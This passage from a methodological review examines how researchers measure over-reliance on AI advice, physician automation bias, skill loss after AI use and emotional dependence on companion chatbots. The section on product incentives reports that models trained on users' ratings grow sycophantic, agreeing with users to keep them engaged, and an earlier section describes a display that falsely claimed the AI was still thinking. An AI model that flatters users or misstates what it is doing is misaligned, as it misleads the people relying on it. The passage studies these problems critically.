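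Srinivasan and Thomason also add the over-reliance and under-reliance rates to check that a remedy has not replaced one failure with another. But the sum can stay the same while decisions get worse. With 50 cases of right advice and 20 of wrong advice, lowering over-reliance by ten points prevents two wrong decisions, while raising under-reliance by ten points causes five. Final accuracy, which they also report, does not have this weakness.

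Part of the benefit may come from slowing people down. Participants who received a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, and no group waited that long with the advice alone. Cognitive forcing features make people think before they see or accept advice. One example is asking for a first answer, which every participant in these experiments had already given.

A separate experiment on the science questions tested pauses alone. When trust was high, a compulsory ten-second wait after the advice appeared reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. Showing a message for ten seconds that the AI was thinking did not help when trust was low. The message was also untrue, because the AI did no further reasoning. Accuracy doesn't account for the time that pauses take. Someone who receives 50 recommendations a day would lose about eight minutes if every one came with a ten-second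 wait, and might abandon the tool to avoid the waits.

Adaptive help can also mislead users, because a counter-explanation appears whenever trust is high, even when the AI is right or is so much better than the user that high trust is justified. The method also requires a measure of the user's trust, which participants in this study reported after every problem. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of inferring trust from the interaction alone, but none scored above 0.5 at detecting low or high trust, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

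### Accuracy cues and warning colours

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tests a remedy for the problem found in the first physician trial, run by the same team, in which planted errors lowered diagnostic scores. In the new trial, 72 physicians trained to use language models diagnosed six written cases adapted from real ones. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate and clinically significant errors. Both groups could see the flawed recommendations, but only one group received warnings with the advice.

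The warnings had two parts. One told physicians how accurate ChatGPT was on standard medical test cases. The other was a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. According to the trial's registration, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour:

- **Red** meant that average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
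- **Orange** meant that it was above that level but below 100%.
- **Green** meant that it was 100%.

Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score averages all six cases, half of which came with wrong advice, and the published summary does not report the two halves separately. If the warnings made no difference when the advice was right, they raised scores by about 15 points when it was wrong. The average gain would be the same if the warnings also made physicians doubt right advice, and so lowered scores by five points on those cases but raised them by about 20 on the others. In a clinic where 5% of the advice is wrong, those same effects would lower the average score by almost four points.

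The trial tested both parts together, so it cannot show which one helped. Either could mislead physicians. Accuracy on standard test cases may be much higher than on a clinic's own patients, so a high figure could reassure physicians when they should be checking the advice. The colours depend on the models' confidence, and the models can be confident when they are wrong. Green requires all three models to be completely confident, so it may hardly ever appear. Most sound advice would then be orange, and physicians might learn to ignore that colour.

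The planted errors probably made the colours look more useful than they would be in practice. GPT-5.1 helped to rate recommendations that the researchers had altered, so it may have detected errors that it would not have made. When a model makes a natural error, it is more likely to rate its own answer as correct, and other models may make the same mistake. The colour would then reassure people when they most needed a warning. A follow-up trial should use natural errors and report how often each colour appeared beside right and wrong advice.

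### When a product benefits from more use

A company that sells an AI product usually wants people to keep using it, even though they may be better off relying on it less. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy because it encourages use. Training can increase sycophancy, since developers often train models on users' immediate ratings, and users rate agreeable replies highly.

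In the uncertainty experiment, the version with first-person uncertainty improved accuracy the most, but people were least willing to use it again. A company would reject this version if it compared only retention, and might overlook the users it would lose if it compared only accuracy. Improving accuracy and retaining users do not always conflict. If Wolczynski and colleagues are right, giving confident users less advice could keep them receptive to it, although participants in their study had no way to stop using the AI.

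To measure both over-reliance and abandonment, a trial can randomly assign people to versions of a product for several weeks and record who is still using it on later days. At intervals, everyone completes tasks with known answers, including people who have stopped using the product. Those who still use it have it available for these tasks, and some of its outputs are wrong, so the trial also measures how often they accept wrong outputs and reject right ones.

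Suppose 1,000 people receive an agreeable version of an AI and another 1,000 receive a candid version that challenges them more. After a month, 600 still use the agreeable version and 500 still use the candid one. Those still using the agreeable version get 70% of the tasks right, those still using the candid version get 80%, and people who stopped using either version get 65%.

| | Agreeable version | Candid version |
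|---|---|---|
| Still using it | 60% | 50% |
| Accuracy of those still using it | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy of everyone offered it | 68% | 72.5% |

The candid version keeps a sixth fewer users than the agreeable one, but people do better with it overall. If these accuracy rates stayed the same, the two versions would be equally good for the people offered them only once the share of users staying with the candid one fell to 20%. The company would still have a commercial reason to choose the agreeable one.

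As in the Copilot experiment, the calculation has to include everyone offered the product. Researchers also have to follow users who leave for another product. If these users switch to a more agreeable rival, the candid version may have lost them without reducing their over-reliance on AI.

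## Measuring dependence and emotional reliance

Dependence is a lasting pattern in which a person's skill, persistence or wellbeing comes to require the AI. It differs from over-reliance, which can be a single act of following a wrong answer, and it can develop even if the AI is never wrong. A student who copies correct solutions from a chatbot all term never accepts a wrong answer, but may be unable to solve similar problems in an exam. To detect dependence, researchers have to observe people without the AI.

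### The withdrawal test

A withdrawal test has four steps:

1. Everyone works without AI, which gives a starting score.
2. Researchers randomly give some participants an AI to practise with, while the others practise alone.
3. They take the AI away.
4. Both groups do the same new tasks unaided.

The starting score helps distinguish lost skill from missed learning, because either can produce the same gap in final scores. Suppose people who practised alone score 70% at the end and people who practised with AI score 62%. If both groups started at 60%, the AI users missed most of the benefit of practice but lost no skill. If both started at 70%, the AI users got worse.

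A test given right after participants lose access to the AI can't show that the effect lasts. Researchers need to repeat it days or weeks later before they can call the result dependence.

### Persistence after AI help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments of this kind. The researchers recruited 1,222 people online and analysed data from 1,058. Participants solved fraction problems in the first two experiments and answered reading questions in the third. Those in the AI group could ask GPT-5, which already had the solution to each problem. After 5 to 12 practice problems, the researchers removed GPT-5 without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

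| | People analysed (AI, control) | Solved unaided (AI, control) | Skipped (AI, control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, fractions | 185, 120 | 57%, 74% | 20%, 11% |
| Second experiment, fractions | 308, 277 | 71%, 77% | 10%, 7% |
| Third experiment, reading | 85, 83 | 76%, 89% | 8%, 1% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one in skipping in the second experiment (p = 0.239).

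The first experiment has the largest gap in problems solved, but it is the least reliable. It had no pretest, so the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, and people in the AI group could avoid exclusion by asking the AI for answers. Exclusions, including some for failing an attention check, removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. If both groups had the same share of people who would have been excluded without AI help, about 44 of them stayed in the AI group. If those 44 solved none of the final problems, the rest of the AI group solved about 75%, the same as the control group.

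Liu and colleagues acknowledged this problem and fixed it in the second experiment by excluding people based on an unaided pretest. The gap in problems solved then shrank to six points. For fractions, there is therefore reasonable evidence that AI help reduced unaided performance, but weak evidence that it reduced persistence. The reading experiment supports both claims, although it also counted any answer that took less than five seconds as a skip.

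Participants who skipped a problem were giving up on the task, not on the AI, which they no longer had. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of motivation that is independent of ability, but people also skip problems they can't do. Skipped problems also count as unsolved, so the skip rate and the solve rate overlap. In the second experiment, the AI group solved about 79% of the problems they attempted and the control group about 83%, so skipping explains only part of the six-point gap in solve rates.

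#### People who asked for direct answers

After the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used it.

| | People | Solved unaided | Change from pretest | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly direct answers | 189 | 65% | −11 points | 13% |
| Hints or clarifications | 82 | 76% | +5 points | 5% |
| Did not use the AI | 37 | 89% | +11 points | 7% |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | +1 point | 7% |

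People who asked for direct answers did worse than every other group and worse than they had on the pretest. But the researchers randomised access to the AI, not how people used it. People who wanted to finish quickly may have been more likely both to ask for answers and to give up later.

The results of the people who ignored the AI show that such differences matter. They practised without its help, as the control group did, but their solve rate on the final problems was 12 percentage points higher. That difference is about 2.6 times its standard error, and the AI can hardly have caused it. The groups had similar pretest results, but the pretest had only three easy problems, so it was a crude measure of skill and effort.

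The randomised comparison still allows a rough estimate of the harm from direct answers. If access to the AI harmed only the 61% who took them, the six-point gap between the full groups implies that those people lost about ten points. To test whether direct answers do more harm than hints, researchers would have to randomly assign people to an AI that gives one or the other. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Bastani and colleagues that came close to this design. High school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, and a version designed as a tutor reduced the harm.

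Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. Quick answers may change how long people expect a problem to take, so working alone feels harder. People who get answers from an AI also don't find out what they can solve themselves. The experiments tested neither explanation, and each session lasted only about 15 minutes, with no follow-up.

### Detecting growths in the bowel without AI

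Professionals who use AI for months could lose skills they already have. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four centres in Poland. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, but it ran only on some days.

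The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software arrived. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) or a cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma or cancer were 31% lower.

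The study was observational and had no comparison centres without AI, so it is too strong to call this "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling", as an outside commentator quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025) did. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that time trends, seasonal variation or a different mix of patients could also explain the fall.

At least one important condition did change, because Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres could then take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 eligible examinations in the first period and 1,382, with and without AI, in the second. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The study has no data on how long each inspection took.

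The results of the examinations with AI are another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them (186 of 734), which is also below the 28.4% they had found before the software was introduced, even though such software raised detection by about eight percentage points in earlier randomised trials. If adenomas were less common among the later patients, detection would fall both with and without AI.

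Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest, from the same figures, that using AI had made the doctors worse at working without it, and that this may also have happened in the randomised trials. If so, those trials overstate the benefit of AI, because they compare performance with AI to unaided performance that had already declined. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring unaided performance before anyone uses the AI.

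One of the researchers, Yuichi Mori, says in *Scientific American* that more studies are needed to confirm the effect. Mori also worked on a Norwegian trial that followed doctors before, during and after AI use. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) recorded how often 13 doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 5,013 colonoscopies.

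| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's unaided performance changed significantly. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors differs from the Polish one by only about 1.8 times the standard error of the difference, so the two studies do not clearly conflict.

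For the inexperienced doctors, the last phase came about 17 months after the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer examinations in that phase. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, and none worked without AI throughout. A stronger trial would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for several months and others to work without it, then compare how well both groups perform without it.

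### Emotional reliance

When people turn to chatbots for comfort and company, there may be no wrong answer for them to accept. *From Reliance to Overreliance*, a study of conversations with companion chatbots, defines emotional reliance as turning to an AI for emotional support and help in managing emotions. The paper does not treat this as a problem in itself, but calls it over-reliance when it grows more intense or compulsive, excludes other people, or reduces the person's autonomy. By this definition, someone who enjoys a nightly chat with a companion chatbot isn't necessarily over-reliant, but may be if they let it decide whether they should leave their partner.

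Questionnaires are the simplest way to measure dependence. One scale, LLM-D12, separates dependence on a language model for tasks from dependence on it as a relationship. Questionnaires can capture feelings that people never type into a chat, but they rely on people to recognise and admit their dependence.

Researchers can also label behaviour in transcripts. *From Reliance to Overreliance* drew the 14 behaviours it labels from 44 earlier works. It listed 35 kinds of harm separately, to test whether the behaviours and harms occur together. Its 114 conversations came from 110 adults who donated chats from the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. The researchers excluded chats that were only role-play.

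Three to five people labelled each conversation independently, and the researchers kept the labels that a majority supported. The labellers agreed fairly well before discussing their differences. The median Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.73 for the behaviours. Alpha was lowest, at 0.53, for compulsively returning to the chatbot.

Agreement on the labels does not prove that they capture over-reliance. Two behaviours, sharing one's private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion, account for 62% of the 1,711 labels, but neither is necessarily compulsive, exclusive or a loss of autonomy. Only 1.3% of the labels are for the three behaviours that closely match the words "compulsive" and "exclusive": returning compulsively, claiming an exclusive bond and feeling no need to talk to others. So 63% of the conversations contained at least one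 of the 14 behaviours, but far fewer may have involved over-reliance as the study defines it.

The automated detectors missed all six instances of two of those three behaviours, compulsive return and feeling no need to talk to others. Both behaviours were very rare in the sample. Transcripts may also be too short to show a lasting pattern. Half of the 63 donors whose chats had usable timestamps had histories spanning about two and a half hours or less.

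The labellers found harm linked to the AI in 12 of the 114 conversations. At least 60 of the 72 conversations with a relevant behaviour therefore showed no such harm, though some harms would not appear in a chat. "Emotional dependence" is also listed as a behaviour and "dependency" as a harm, so some of the association between behaviours and harms comes from labelling much the same thing twice.

### Trials lasting weeks

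To test whether chatbots cause loneliness or dependence, researchers can randomly assign people to use different chatbots, or none, for several weeks and measure loneliness, dependence and time with other people at the start and end. A single questionnaire or a transcript cannot show whether the chatbot was the cause.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) summarises longitudinal experimental work in which heavier chatbot use was associated with greater loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use, and with less social interaction. This association does not establish that heavy use caused these problems, because participants may choose how long to chat even in a randomised trial.

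Suppose half the participants start with a loneliness score of 4 out of 5 and use a chatbot for 40 minutes a day, while the others start at 2 and use it for 10 minutes. If nobody's loneliness changes, the heavy users will still score twice as high at the end. Adjusting for starting scores would correct for this, but not for events during the trial that change both loneliness and chatbot use. For example, a participant whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and chat more.

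Comparing everyone assigned to one condition with everyone assigned to another avoids both problems. If every group uses a chatbot, the trial can compare versions but can't show whether people would be better off without one. A trial of dependence would also need a final stage in which people stop using the chatbot. That stage could harm people who are attached to it.

### When a companion changes or disappears

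Companies have withdrawn or changed chatbots that users were attached to, though not as controlled experiments. Do and colleagues describe a study by Banks of 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down in 2023. Many experienced the loss as a literal or metaphorical death and tried to recreate their companion on another platform. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, users could still talk to their companions, but some felt that the companions had become someone else and mourned them.

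Do and colleagues collected 30 such disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. For 19 of the disruptions, they analysed about seven million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each disruption to 14 days after. They used software to classify whether each post or comment expressed anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts or other forms of distress. They adjusted for earlier trends and for changes in three unrelated Reddit communities.

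When a disruption began, the odds of a post expressing anxiety rose by about 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 12%. If 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, a 12% rise in the odds would make that about 2.2%. The estimate for suicidal thoughts is less certain than the other two because its 95% interval includes the possibility of no change. Expressions of suicidal thoughts and loneliness rose more when the disruption removed something users needed to continue the relationship. Expressions of loneliness also rose more when the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations.

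These figures describe communities, not individual users. Distressed users may post more after a change while contented ones stay silent, so the share of distressed posts could rise more than the share of distressed users. The researchers also chose most events partly because users had reacted badly; the exceptions were events where people lost access completely. The results are good evidence that some disruptions cause distress, but they can't show how many users are distressed or for how long.

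#### Voluntary and forced endings

Do and colleagues included only changes that companies made, so their results do not apply to people who chose to leave. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared both kinds of ending in about 800 Reddit posts. People who ended the relationship themselves were more likely to write as if it was over and to move on. Those who blamed the company for a change often believed their companion was still intact and could be rescued, and some repeatedly tried to restore it.

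People who chose to leave sometimes still felt pain. One user deleted an app to spend more time with his family and then felt empty. Another left because a companion had given them the confidence to come out as transgender and they wanted to live fully offline. The difference in closure is also uncertain because people who leave without regret have little reason to post about it.

If a study combines people who chose to stop using a companion app with people who lost access to one, its average may describe neither group. For example, it might combine 20 people who chose to leave one app with 20 who lost access when a different app shut down.

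| | People | Still distressed a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to leave | 20 | 2 (10%) |
| Lost access | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Combined | 40 | 12 (30%) |

Only the first group abandoned the AI. In a survival analysis of abandonment, researchers should count the people who lost access as users until the shutdown and then remove them from the calculation, as they would with people who drop out of a study. They should still follow these people, because they may move to another companion and remain just as dependent.

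Some endings are hard to classify. Zhang and Xie (2026), in *The fragility of AI companionship*, interviewed 25 people with close relationships with chatbots and found that some coped with uncertainty, including about what the company might change, by disengaging. Someone who leaves after an unwelcome update has made a choice, but might have stayed otherwise. Studies should therefore record who ended the use and what prompted it. They should not assume that leaving is a failure, because it may be a recovery for someone who has become dependent.

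Researchers should also account for the distress that follows forced endings when they run withdrawal tests. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which a warning before an AI interaction ended reduced feelings of loss, especially among people who were more attached. Suddenly removing a fraction-solving assistant does participants little harm, but researchers testing companion chatbots should tell people the end date before they join and offer support after the trial. They could also recruit people who don't yet have a companion, to avoid cutting off an established relationship. Participants may still become attached during the trial. Those who know the end date may also hold back emotionally, so the trial could understate how dependent ordinary users become.
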